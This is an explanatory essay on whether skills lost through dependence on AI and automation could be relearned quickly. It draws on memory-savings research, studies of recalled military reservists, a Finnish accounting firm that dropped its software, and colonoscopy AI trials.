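# Could lost human skills be relearned quickly if they were needed again?

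## The claim that lost skills can be relearned

In writing about artificial intelligence, "enfeeblement" means a society's gradual loss of the human ability to manage without AI. It can happen without an accident or a hostile machine. People hand a task to an AI system because it does the task better or more cheaply, then they stop practising, and the next generation sees little reason to start. How much this matters depends heavily on whether people could relearn the skill if they had to. A loss that a few months of practice would repair is a nuisance, but one that takes thirty years to repair could be a catastrophe if the skill is suddenly needed.

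In a 2019 interview with Maciej Chojnowski, the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that more than a hundred billion people have lived, and that together they spent around a trillion person-years learning and teaching. Each generation had to repeat the effort because written knowledge was of no use until someone learned it. Machines can now store the knowledge and act on it themselves. Russell warned that once the practical incentive to pass civilisation on disappears, "it will be very hard to reverse the process."

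A related worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over work in all three. This happens partly because a state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them. People who have lost the skills to do the work cannot easily take it back. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* adds that public reasoning is already getting worse and institutions are already unable to repair it, so dependence on AI will take root faster and be harder to undo.

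### Losing a skill and never having it

At sea, for example, a satellite receiver shows a ship's position at a glance. Before such receivers, an officer far from land used a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, and noted the time to the second. The officer then looked up the body's position in an almanac and calculated a line on the chart that the ship had to be on. A second measurement gave a second line, and the ship was where the two crossed.

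An officer who learned to navigate by sextant at college but has not touched one for fifteen years has undergone deskilling, the fading of a skill through disuse. A cadet who has only ever read positions off a screen has undergone never-skilling, because the machine did the work through which the cadet would have learned. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between trainee doctors who lose a skill through disuse and those who never acquire one they should have developed. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila says that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, and that the next programmers may never understand the foundations of coding if they lack hands-on experience.

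Given enough time, deskilling turns into never-skilling, where people never learn the skill at all. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted this in 1983, when writing about automation in power stations and aircraft. As Vivian Voss paraphrases her argument, today's operators rely on skills that an earlier generation built up by doing the work by hand, and their successors will not have those skills.

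### The optimistic reply

The usual answer is that people can relearn a skill once they need it. In *90% accuracy is terrible*, cpitrat (2024), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN.net, pointed out that Socrates worried about writing and that later critics worried about pocket calculators, television and the internet. Some skills did disappear, cpitrat argued, but only because people had less use for them, and people lost fluency rather than knowledge. They still know how to multiply, for example, even if they have grown slow at it. If the need returns, "we practice and get better at it."

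Several arguments strengthen this claim. Practice takes time, and a society that kept up every skill it ever had would have little time left for new ones. If a skill is unlikely to be needed again, it can be sensible to let it lapse and relearn it later if necessary. The skill faded because people had no motive to keep it, and an emergency would restore that motive. This partly answers Russell, who named a missing incentive as the obstacle. People would also have manuals, textbooks, drawings and hours of video to learn from, far more than any earlier society left behind. AI, the technology that let the skill fade, could also help teach it again. A human teacher can take only so many pupils, but a program that teaches well can teach a million people at once for little more than the cost of running it.

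Other writers support parts of this argument without endorsing all of it. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) place calculators, satellite positioning and the internet in a long line of aids to cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce mental work. People have typically both welcomed such aids and worried about them. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in "The age of de-skilling", a 2025 essay for The Atlantic, accepts that de-skilling plainly exists and asks what kind of thing it is. In the extract printed in The Week's *‘The worry is far from fanciful’*, he calls it a catchall term for losses of different kinds, "some costly, some trivial, some oddly generative." Even a long list of faded skills therefore proves little until someone sorts it by kind of loss, though this doesn't show that the skills would come back.

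Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, agree with the optimists that earlier aids, from writing to computers, often led people to reorganise their mental work and specialise, without any general decline. But they argue that AI takes over the reasoning on which expertise depends, whereas earlier tools took over procedures, and that reclaiming independent judgement could become prohibitively difficult.

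### Whether, how fast and by how many

Two people objected to cpitrat's comment, though neither disputed that people can regain a skill. One of them, Wol, argued that if the world suddenly lost fossil fuels, it would need a great many horses, and blacksmiths to shoe them. Blacksmiths still exist, so nobody would have to rediscover the craft, but Wol thought expanding it fast enough to meet the demand would be "pretty much out of the question."

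Another commenter, farnz, asked how long relearning would take. From the 1950s to the 1970s, France ran large programmes to train people to work safely on nuclear reactors, then let them decline. Now that it is training replacements for retiring workers, farnz wrote, it is finding that nobody wrote down much of what those workers know. Experienced operators can tell a harmless passing state from a worrying one, partly because colleagues corrected them when following the textbook was wrong. This is tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but have not written down and often cannot fully put into words. farnz expected France to be able to recover all of it within about twenty years.

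The claim that people could relearn a lost skill involves three separate questions: whether anyone can regain it at all, how long that takes, and how many people can do it. One enthusiast who learns celestial navigation from library books and a sextant may be enough to answer the first, but would not show that a merchant fleet could get the thousands of navigators it needed by winter.

Recovery time, which combines the three, is the time from noticing that a skill is missing to having enough people able to use it. Whether it is tolerable depends on the buffer time, which is how long a society can get by without the skill before serious harm follows. Twenty years of retraining would be acceptable for a skill with a fifty-year buffer but useless for one with a one-month buffer. If the satellite signals stopped tomorrow, ships could keep to the coasts or wait in port while shops sold down their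 stocks, and until those stocks ran out the shortage of navigators would mostly cost money.

Some writers deny that recovery is possible, or come close to it. The forum post *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy* argues that if one AI failure sets off others across connected systems, and no human expert can step in, the system becomes "non-recoverable." *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, makes the milder claim that organisations often believe abilities will return naturally once they remove an AI system, but may find that they lack skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in human decisions. This is evidence against the view that skills return without effort, which few optimists would defend.

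*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents the pessimistic case as a mathematical model in which recovery depends on residual skill, the skill a person or society still has when relearning begins. Cutting residual skill from 0.25 to 0.01 on the model's scale lengthens recovery from 28 time units to about 78, and the paper calls dependence "practically irreversible" when institutions retain very little. But skill still recovers in the 0.01 case, although it takes about 2.8 times as long. The paper also likens societies that delegate their skills to cave fish that lost their eyes. This comparison seems weakest on the point that matters here, because a society may still have written instructions for the skills it dropped, and a fish has none for building an eye. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with the collapse of whole civilisations, sets a fair standard of proof for claims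 of permanent loss. Anyone who makes such a claim has to explain why rebuilding would stay out of reach, because failure to recover by a particular date does not show that a loss is permanent.

Several pessimists do have an explanation, but it concerns willingness more than ability. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise would take such large and sustained investment that no institution could rationally choose it over AI systems that already do the job. The paper leaves where the threshold lies as a research question.

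Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, derives a similar result from imitation alone. Each person in the model has a skill *s* between 0 and 1, and earns *s* by working without AI or a fixed benefit *b* by working with it. Practice raises skill, and someone who starts from zero reaches 1 − e^(−λt) after time *t*, where λ is the speed of learning. Relying on AI lets skill decay towards zero. People occasionally look at a peer and are more likely to copy one who earns more. A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* exceeds 1, which is what an expert earns without AI.

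Going back is harder because someone has to give up AI, start with almost no skill, and relearn enough to attract imitators before slipping back. In the limit where earnings only slightly influence people's choices, relearning spreads through the population only if *b* is below ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is twice the speed of learning divided by the rate at which people reconsider what they do. With ρ at 0.4, the threshold is about 0.29. Everyone would therefore keep using an AI whose work had fallen to half the value of an expert's.

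Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so its numbers only illustrate a mechanism. In the model, anyone who practises for long enough approaches full skill. The population still stays dependent because people could take up AI without any loss, but must do bad work for a while if they stop using it. The threshold of return depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forget, which is why Lambiotte suggests training for people who go back to working unaided. This does little to weaken the optimistic reply if the AI has gone and people have no choice, but it does give a reason to doubt that they will relearn much while the AI still works.

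### Four starting points

How hard a skill is to regain depends on who and what is left when people start relearning it. Suppose satellite navigation fails permanently and the world's ships need navigators who can use a sextant.

A lost skill is easiest to recover while people who once used it are still alive. Ship's officers who used to take sights with a sextant every day may now be slow and make mistakes, but they need practice more than instruction. People generally relearn a skill in less time than they first took to learn it, and psychologists call the proportion of time saved "savings". This advantage is limited to people who learned the skill before, and there are fewer of them each year.

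In the next case, the only people who still have the skill are a few instructors and hobbyists, far too few to staff a fleet but able to teach others. Every pupil starts from scratch, but a teacher can stand beside them on a moving deck and correct mistakes that no book mentions, so tacit knowledge can still be passed on. The speed of relearning then depends on how soon pupils can teach. If 100 instructors each trained ten people a year, they would need fifty years to produce 50,000 navigators by themselves, but only three if every pupil also began training ten people a year the following year.

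Relearning is harder when only records remain. Navigation manuals set out the whole calculation, and a patient reader could probably master it in weeks. They help less with handling a sextant in a swell or judging whether haze has hidden the true horizon. Small errors also matter, since a clock that is four seconds out can shift the calculated position by a nautical mile. Someone who learns alone may end up with what Tsim and colleagues call mis-skilling, a flawed competency that is mistaken for real skill. A learner navigator can check for this by taking a sight from a beach whose position is on the map and seeing how far off the answer is, but a trainee reactor operator has no equivalent check. Records can also depend on other skills. An almanac covers a particular year, so somebody has to know how to compute the next one.

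In the last case, nothing remains and people have to invent the skill again. They might at least remember that ships once crossed oceans without satellites, and so know that a solution exists. The first invention was slow. European ships had been crossing the Atlantic for more than two and a half centuries before their officers had a dependable way to find longitude at sea. A total loss is hard to imagine for something as widely documented as navigation, but easier to imagine for a process that one factory kept secret.

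AI tutors are hard to place in this scheme, because a tutor that has learned only from text may be closer to a very good library than to an experienced practitioner. People also could not use an AI tutor if they had lost access to the AI itself.

Relearning also becomes harder if a society does nothing, because people with the skills age. Retired officers could go back to sea today, but in thirty years only a few might be left to teach, and after that only their manuals would remain. A commenter under *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy* thought this decline could be avoided by training people to take over from AI and staging outages, much as airline pilots train to fly by hand in case equipment fails. Such drills maintain skills so that people don't have to relearn them, but someone has to pay for the drills even in years when nothing goes wrong.

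## How quickly people regain skills they once had

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published a way to measure savings, the head start that people have when they relearn something. He timed himself learning something, waited, and then timed himself learning it again:

savings = (original time − relearning time) / original time

If a skill took 100 hours to learn and 40 hours to relearn, the learner saved 60% of the original time. Both times must be measured to the same level of skill. If a typist first took fifty days to reach sixty words a minute, and later gave up retraining after eleven days, having reached only forty-five, the saving is not 78%, because the typist had not regained the original speed.

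Ebbinghaus worked with nonsense syllables, since real verse called up too many associations and made his results erratic. He read rows of thirteen syllables aloud, at two and a half syllables a second, until he could recite each row twice without a mistake. He then relearned the rows after gaps of between about twenty minutes and 31 days. The work took seven months, often with several sessions a day, and he was the only subject. He summarised the results in a formula:

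b = 100k / ((log t)^c + k)

Here b is the savings as a percentage, t is the time since learning in minutes, the logarithm is to base ten, and the constants are k = 1.84 and c = 1.25. Thirty-one days is 44,640 minutes, which has a logarithm of 4.65. Raising that to the power 1.25 gives 6.83, and adding k gives 8.67, so b is 184 divided by 8.67, or about 21%. The formula also gives 57% after twenty minutes and 30% after a day, compared with the 33.7% Ebbinghaus measured. Most of the loss therefore comes on the first day. The curve then flattens and would still give 17% after a year, although that is far longer than any gap he tested.

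Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*. Dros, then 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists of Dutch-sounding syllables, and the savings fell much as they had in 1880. The main difference from a smooth curve was a small jump upwards after 24 hours, which some psychologists attribute to sleep. The replication makes it unlikely that Ebbinghaus had a highly unusual memory. But it adds only one more person, who also learned material with no practical use, so we can infer very little from the percentages about how quickly people would relearn navigation or surgery.

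Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, show that savings equal the fraction of a memory that has survived, however long the original learning took, if each minute of study adds the same amount, *v*, to the memory's strength. Learning for a time L builds a strength of *v*L. After a gap, a fraction *f* of this survives, and the learner has to study for a further time R to restore the rest. So *v*L*f* + *v*R = *v*L, which rearranges to (L − R)/L = *f*, where the left-hand side is the savings.

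Savings percentages can be misleading when the original training was long. With savings of 60%, a skill that took ten hours to learn takes four hours to regain, but one that took ten years still takes four years. Comparing percentages also assumes that people learn at a steady rate. That assumption fits Ebbinghaus's lists well but probably fits most trades poorly, because apprentices tend to improve quickly at first and slowly later on. When learning isn't steady, savings of 60% aren't necessarily twice as good as savings of 30%, and a figure for one standard of performance may not hold for a higher one.

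### Why a lost skill can come back quickly

One of the longest gaps in practice studied for a practical skill comes from an experiment with a pursuit rotor. This is a turntable that goes round once a second, carrying a small brass target that a person tries to keep touching with a hinged stylus. In *Long-term retention of a simple motor skill*, Ammons (1988) used the local telephone directory to trace 13 men who had practised on one as students in Montana. They had done three eight-minute sessions with five-minute rests between them, and Ammons had them repeat the same schedule an average of 15.5 years later.

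For the first eight minutes the men did about as well as beginners. After a five-minute rest, their scores jumped to the level of two control groups who had practised as much but had been away for only a week. But their scores fell faster than the controls' towards the end of each spell. Ammons concluded that the men had kept what they learned and had lost only the boost that practised people normally get from a rest.

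The first eight minutes alone would have suggested that nothing was left of the skill. The result is striking, but it comes from 13 people who had practised a simple movement for only 24 minutes in their lives. There is also little to compare it with, as Ammons counted only eleven earlier studies of physical skills with gaps of between three months and two years. Murre and Dros mention that researchers who study forgotten foreign languages also use savings, in an improved version with a lower pass mark, such as half the words correct, because the time taken to reach a perfect score is unreliable.

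There is much more evidence on how fast skills fade than on how fast people regain them. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review in Psychological Bulletin, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when researchers scored accuracy, about 13 months when they scored speed, and 11 months when they scored a mix of the two. If the losses continued at the same rate, people would lose all their gains after 13 months for accuracy and 26 for speed. An earlier version of the analysis, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), also estimated that people would lose all their initial gains within one to two and a half years.

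These figures look much worse than the pursuit-rotor result, but they measure something different. Decay studies measure how well people perform when they return to a skill, while savings depend on how long they then take to recover it. People can perform badly at first and still recover quickly. Suppose that reciting a list requires a memory strength of 100, and that after a month the strength has fallen to 80. The person fails the recital, so the list appears lost on a test of performance. But if memory strength grows steadily with study, relearning the list takes only a fifth of the original study time.

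Tests can also make it hard to tell retention from relearning, because people relearn while taking them. A returning pilot who spends an hour in a simulator may be rusty for ten minutes and competent for fifty, and the average score will hide most of the loss. *Procedural skill retention and decay* therefore includes separating the two among its main recommendations. Its half-lives are a good guide to when someone needs a refresher course, but they don't show how long the course should be.

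Many of the skills a society might need in a hurry belong to crews and operating teams, and psychologists know much less about these than about individual skills. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, searched the literature from 2012 to mid-2024 and found 67 papers on the decay of individual skills and three on the decay of team skills. They then trained 81 students, in 27 teams of three, on a computer simulation of an oil-rig fire, in which the students put out flames, treated and collected survivors, and shut off valves. In team missions, one student commanded the rig workers, another the helicopters and the third the boats. In solo missions, each student commanded all three.

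The students trained for five hours over two days, then returned for two hours after an average break of 73 days. Teams that went straight into a team mission did worst. Teams lost less skill when their members had just done a mission alone, but practising as a team did little for solo performance.

A likely reason is that the solo mission made each student practice every part of the job, including the parts that teammates normally handled. This could be useful when bringing back a ship's bridge crew or a control-room shift, because individual practice is easier to arrange than practice with the whole crew. But in other laboratory work that Arthur and colleagues describe, differences in how members of simulated drone crews interacted explained more of the teams' decline than differences in individual competence did, although the crews soon recovered. Unlike many real crews, none of these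 teams had years of experience working together.

### Soldiers called back to duty

This question matters to armies because, in a war, they plan to fill their ranks with people who have already left. The US Army's Individual Ready Reserve consists mostly of former soldiers who have returned to civilian life but can still be recalled. They don't belong to a unit and typically don't train. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the Army called up about 20,000 of them, choosing only people who had left within the previous twelve months.

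*The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation Desert Storm* (Terry, Evans and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 2,641 recalled infantrymen at Fort Benning. They had served for about three years and been off active duty for an average of six months. They received just under seven days' notice. Before training began, about two-thirds thought they needed more training to take up an active assignment.

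Most of the returning soldiers were less rusty than they had feared. In a short-range machine-gun exercise they averaged 26 hits, against 22 for a company of new recruits. At least 92% passed each of the gunnery skills for the Bradley armoured vehicle at the first attempt. Their fitness was poorer. In one company only 51% passed every part of the physical test, though the test took place before dawn on the first day and several men admitted aiming for the minimum.

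*The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) follows the 241 men of that company through ten days of refresher training. Three-quarters of the men qualified with the rifle on the first attempt, and only four of the 204 with recorded scores still failed after up to three more tries. These results were about as good as those of soldiers in active units. A week's notice and ten days of training, plus some processing before and after, were enough to turn civilians back into infantrymen with sound basic skills.

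However, this was not a hard test of memory. Six months is roughly how long newly trained people take to lose half their gains in accuracy, and these men had practised for years. The study also compared them with recruits and serving soldiers, not with their own earlier scores, so it does not give a savings figure.

The company's results also show why "time away" is hard to measure. Rifle scores were unrelated to the number of months a man had spent in the reserve, but they were lower for men who had gone longer since last qualifying with a rifle. Those who had qualified within the past year averaged 27 hits out of 40, and those who had last qualified more than two years earlier averaged 22. Some men had evidently stopped shooting long before they left the Army. Men who had come straight from an active unit also did better than the rest, as did the few with high aptitude scores.

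A two-week mobilisation exercise at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, in 1993 covered much longer gaps. The reservists had been off active duty for between seven months and more than ten years. They were volunteers, so they were probably more willing than the men recalled in 1991. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) analyses 76 of the combat engineers, who lay and clear mines, set explosive charges and put up temporary bridges. Half had served at least one full tour, and the other half had been on active duty only for their initial training, which lasted three to nine months.

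The soldiers spent the last three days of the five-day refresher course on 18 engineering tasks, for which the timetable allowed 27 hours. Before teaching each task, the instructors invited anyone who thought they could still do it to take the test immediately. Very few volunteered, and most of those failed. The instructors then demonstrated the task, let the soldiers practise briefly and tested them. The soldiers completed more than 80% of these tests without an error or a prompt, and well over 90% once the instructors had helped those who got stuck.

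The engineers also took a written test of job knowledge before and after the course. Their average score on the engineering topics it covered rose from 62% to 74%. Serving engineers had scored 72% at the end of their initial training and 76% after their first tour. The participants' average barely changed from about 57% on general soldiering, which the course also covered, and stayed at 48% on topics it left out. They regained only engineering knowledge that the course had retaught.

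The averages hide large differences between groups. The table shows scores on the retaught engineering topics, with aptitude split at the national midpoint of the Army's entrance test.

| Group | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 79 | 92 |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 63 | 64 |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 58 | 83 |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 51 | 65 |

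The Army counted a score of 70% as proficient. After the course, all 18 higher-aptitude soldiers who had served a full tour reached that score, as did 83% of higher-aptitude soldiers with only initial training. Among lower-aptitude soldiers, 50% of those who had served a full tour and 36% of those with only initial training reached it. Experience largely determined how much soldiers still knew when they arrived, but aptitude better predicted how much they knew after the course.

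Time away mattered much less than experience and aptitude. Wisher and colleagues compared soldiers who had been out of the Army for up to two years, for two to four years, and for longer. They found no significant difference in what the soldiers remembered, how much they improved or how well they did the tasks. The Army's policy was to recall the most recent leavers first, but the researchers advised it to give experience and aptitude more weight than the leaving date.

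The evidence for this result is too thin to show that skills last for a decade. Soldiers with only initial training were split by aptitude and time away into groups of about five. In these groups, soldiers who had been away for more than four years completed 11 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks without help than those who had been away for two years or less. A real decline could easily go undetected in samples this small. In a separate analysis of 67 soldiers, time away helped predict written scores after the course. A safer conclusion is that experience and aptitude mattered more than time away over gaps of up to about ten years.

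The tests also came straight after the teaching. Wisher and colleagues warned that a soldier who passes only with a lot of prompting may be copying the instructor, and may be unable to do the task a few weeks later. The results also don't show that retraining takes five days instead of several months, because the course covered only 18 tasks out of a whole trade. In its planning, the Army allowed about two weeks to retrain soldiers who had left recently and about four weeks for others, whereas retraining someone in a different specialty could take several months.

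All these tasks followed set steps, and the researchers cautioned against applying the results to other kinds of skill. *Skill Deterioration and Retraining Needs of Navy Individual Ready Reservists* (Hall, Willis and colleagues, 1986) covered a wider range of jobs in the US Navy's reserve, from builders and hospital corpsmen to sonar operators and code specialists. It asked former sailors in 16 jobs how much supervision they would have needed for each task when they left the Navy, and how much they would need at the time of the survey. In most of the jobs, their answers suggested that brief supervised practice would be enough, but in five, at least some of the sailors needed formal retraining.

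These were the sailors' own estimates, which is a weakness, although soldiers' opinions of their own skills were a good guide to their test results in 1991. Sailors whose civilian work resembled their Navy job had lost much less. People in similar occupations can therefore preserve some of a trade's skills, as long as those occupations have not been automated too. Hall and colleagues also recommended extra training for anyone who had been out of the Navy for more than three years, because the equipment and procedures would probably have changed.

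### The shrinking pool of former practitioners

Having learned a skill before speeds up relearning only for the person who learned it, so the studies of returning soldiers apply only while enough former practitioners are still available.

Suppose a profession has 40,000 members, careers last forty years, and ages are evenly spread, so 1,000 people retire each year. Then a machine takes over the work, and both training and practice stop. After *T* years, the share of former practitioners still of working age is 1 − *T*/40. Half have retired after twenty years, three-quarters after thirty, and all after forty.

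The profession loses experience faster than it loses people. When the work stopped, the average member had practised for twenty years. Twenty years later, the only members still of working age are those who were in the first half of their careers when it stopped, and they had practised for an average of ten years. The profession has kept half its people but only a quarter of its accumulated experience. After thirty years, the 10,000 who remain had practised for an average of five years. If the Army's results are a guide, such short experience is a serious handicap, and a thirty-year gap is about twice as long as the one in the pursuit-rotor experiment.

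Real professions will differ from this pattern in both directions. Some people would come out of retirement in an emergency, which adds a few years. But employers may stop hiring beginners long before they stop using experienced staff. The workforce would then already be older than average when practice ended, and half of it would retire in less than twenty years.

Someone also has to find these people. When the Navy researchers mailed their questionnaires, about 10% of the addresses on file were wrong for most jobs, and about 30% were wrong for the code specialists, even though the Navy kept those files so that it could call on these people in an emergency. A civilian profession that machines had replaced twenty years earlier might have no list at all.

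## What happens when workers lose the automation they relied on

Most of the soldiers recalled in 1991 knew they had been away and expected to be rusty. People who work with automation often have no such warning, because they keep the same job and legal responsibilities while a machine does the part of the work that used to keep them in practice. If they lose the machine, they are still available to their employer but may no longer be able to do the job.

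### An accounting firm without its software

Workers at a Finnish accounting firm lost the automation they relied on. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, under the pseudonym AccComp. The researchers had gone to the firm to study automation in general and found by chance that experienced accountants were struggling with work they used to do by hand.

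The work was fixed-asset accounting. When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over several years, which is called depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax. If it depreciates a €100,000 machine by €10,000 in its accounts in the first year but by €25,000 for tax, someone has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. Otherwise, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

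AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until the firm bought a specialised program. They then only had to enter the price of each asset and choose a depreciation method. The program calculated the depreciation, matched the accounts to the tax figures and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. According to the 2018 paper, the firm used the program for over a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account, gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

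In 2015 AccComp's managers decided to run everything on one general accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They often didn't know how to calculate depreciation or where to report it. The one colleague whose job was to keep up with the rules disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

The accountants had also forgotten, or had never known, that some of the steps existed. Before the switch they were asked what the new system should include, but they couldn't list everything the old one did. One recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences,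 and by the time the accountants understood the problem, two years of entries were missing.

AccComp could not fix this itself. It hired consultants from the company that made the old program, who traced the missing amounts in a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

Meanwhile the accountants taught themselves. They could still open old client records in the discontinued program, so they compared its results with their own and worked backwards to see how it had calculated them. They read its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on courses at the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote their own manuals so that the next person would not have to start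 from scratch.

In November 2016, about a year after the change, three experienced accountants told the researchers that they were still struggling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that by mid-2017 skills were on "a clear upward trend". One accountant later recalled that the work became clearer as she improved and that she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. Recovery was well under way after roughly two years, but nobody can say whether or when it finished. The evidence comes from interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves. The researchers did not test anyone's skill before, during or after the years of automation, so the case covers both loss and recovery but gives no figure for savings.

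Work at AccComp did not become as easy again as it had been with the automation, and the firm never got back the expert who had left. One accountant who had done mostly basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. Her manager was glad that people understood the work again, but complained about how much time it took in a business with thin profit margins. AccComp later tried to automate the more repetitive steps in the new system.

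At least one accountant had no old skill to relearn, because she had not done fixed-asset accounting before the program arrived. Her more experienced colleague had once had the skill and lost it, but the two worked in the same office with the same software, and there was little sign of this difference until the software disappeared.

AccComp also had a lot of help that a whole society might lack, because the skill it had lost was still common elsewhere. The software company had experts for hire, the chamber of commerce had teachers, and the head of AccComp's own accounting centre was highly proficient. If every firm in Finland had lost its software in the same week, they would all have been bidding for the same few consultants. Two years is therefore better read as an example of recovery under fairly good conditions than as a typical figure.

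### Why nobody noticed

The accountants' skills faded unnoticed mainly because the program was so good. It made no mistakes that they could see, and neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports. When the tax office asked about an unusual item, the program had usually already prepared an explanation. One accountant remembered copying it into her reply. Another said "there was no danger" because the software worked.

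The firm had taken some precautions. The program could display an explanation of how it had reached each figure, and its makers offered training. AccComp made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and passing on what they learned. But the accountants seldom opened the explanations, and one admitted to losing interest during training sessions because program updates would cover any change in the law. Outside courses were optional for everyone else, and nobody checked what the accountants still knew. Managers saw the same number of people doing more work and had no reason to interfere.

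Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as two loops that reinforce each other. Relying on the program made accountants complacent, so they paid less attention and their skills faded. This made the manual work look even harder and the program more attractive. Meanwhile, the efficiency gains made managers complacent, so they did not enforce the training that might have slowed the decline.

If nobody notices that workers have lost a skill, errors can build up before relearning begins, as they did for months at AccComp. If each accountant had worked through a few assets by hand every year, AccComp would probably have discovered the problem while the program was still running and the expert was still there.

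### The skills that pilots lose

Research on pilots suggests that automation can erode thinking skills more than manual ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Casner and colleagues (2014) on pilots who fly with a high degree of automation. The pilots' manual skills stayed largely intact, but they became worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Automation also made their minds wander more.

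The manual part of this result fits the pursuit-rotor experiment, in which men kept a simple movement skill for more than fifteen years. Pilots have a further advantage because they still practise flying by hand. The other part resembles what happened at AccComp, where the most serious failure was missing a step that nobody knew was needed, rather than making a wrong calculation.

If an instructor tells a trainee which procedure to carry out during retraining, the trainee doesn't practise working out which one is needed, which is the skill that automation erodes most. A pilot could pass a test of hand-flying and still be slow to realise that an instrument is wrong. Casner's findings concern what pilots lose, not how many hours in a simulator would restore it.

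### Doctors who work with and without AI

Nobody at AccComp measured unaided skill while the automation was running, but a group of Polish clinics happened to do so for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

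*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The system switched on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

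The adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the patients were comparable, that means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer people per 1,000 examined. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the study only compared two periods, so the season, a longer trend or a change in the kind of patient could explain the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. But more of them were men, who have adenomas more often, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

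Margondai and colleagues report further criticisms: the study covered only 19 doctors, it did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, and two other measures of performance showed no significant decline. One of these measures, the average number of adenomas found per examination, did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, but it varied too much for the researchers to rule out chance. Because that drop of about a fifth is nearly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, the measure is weaker evidence against deskilling than it sounds. The other measure is more reassuring, as doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, just as often as before.

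Even if the drop was real, it seems too fast to be ordinary forgetting. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma in three months, especially when they still work unaided on some days. They may have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen and searched less carefully without it. That habit might reverse quickly, but the study could not show this because the clinics kept using AI and the researchers measured only the loss.

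A Norwegian trial followed doctors after they stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors to perform a series of colonoscopies without AI, then a series with it, then another without it. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total between 2021 and 2025. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which does not require a laboratory test.

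| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The doctors apparently hadn't lost skill or learned anything lasting from using it.

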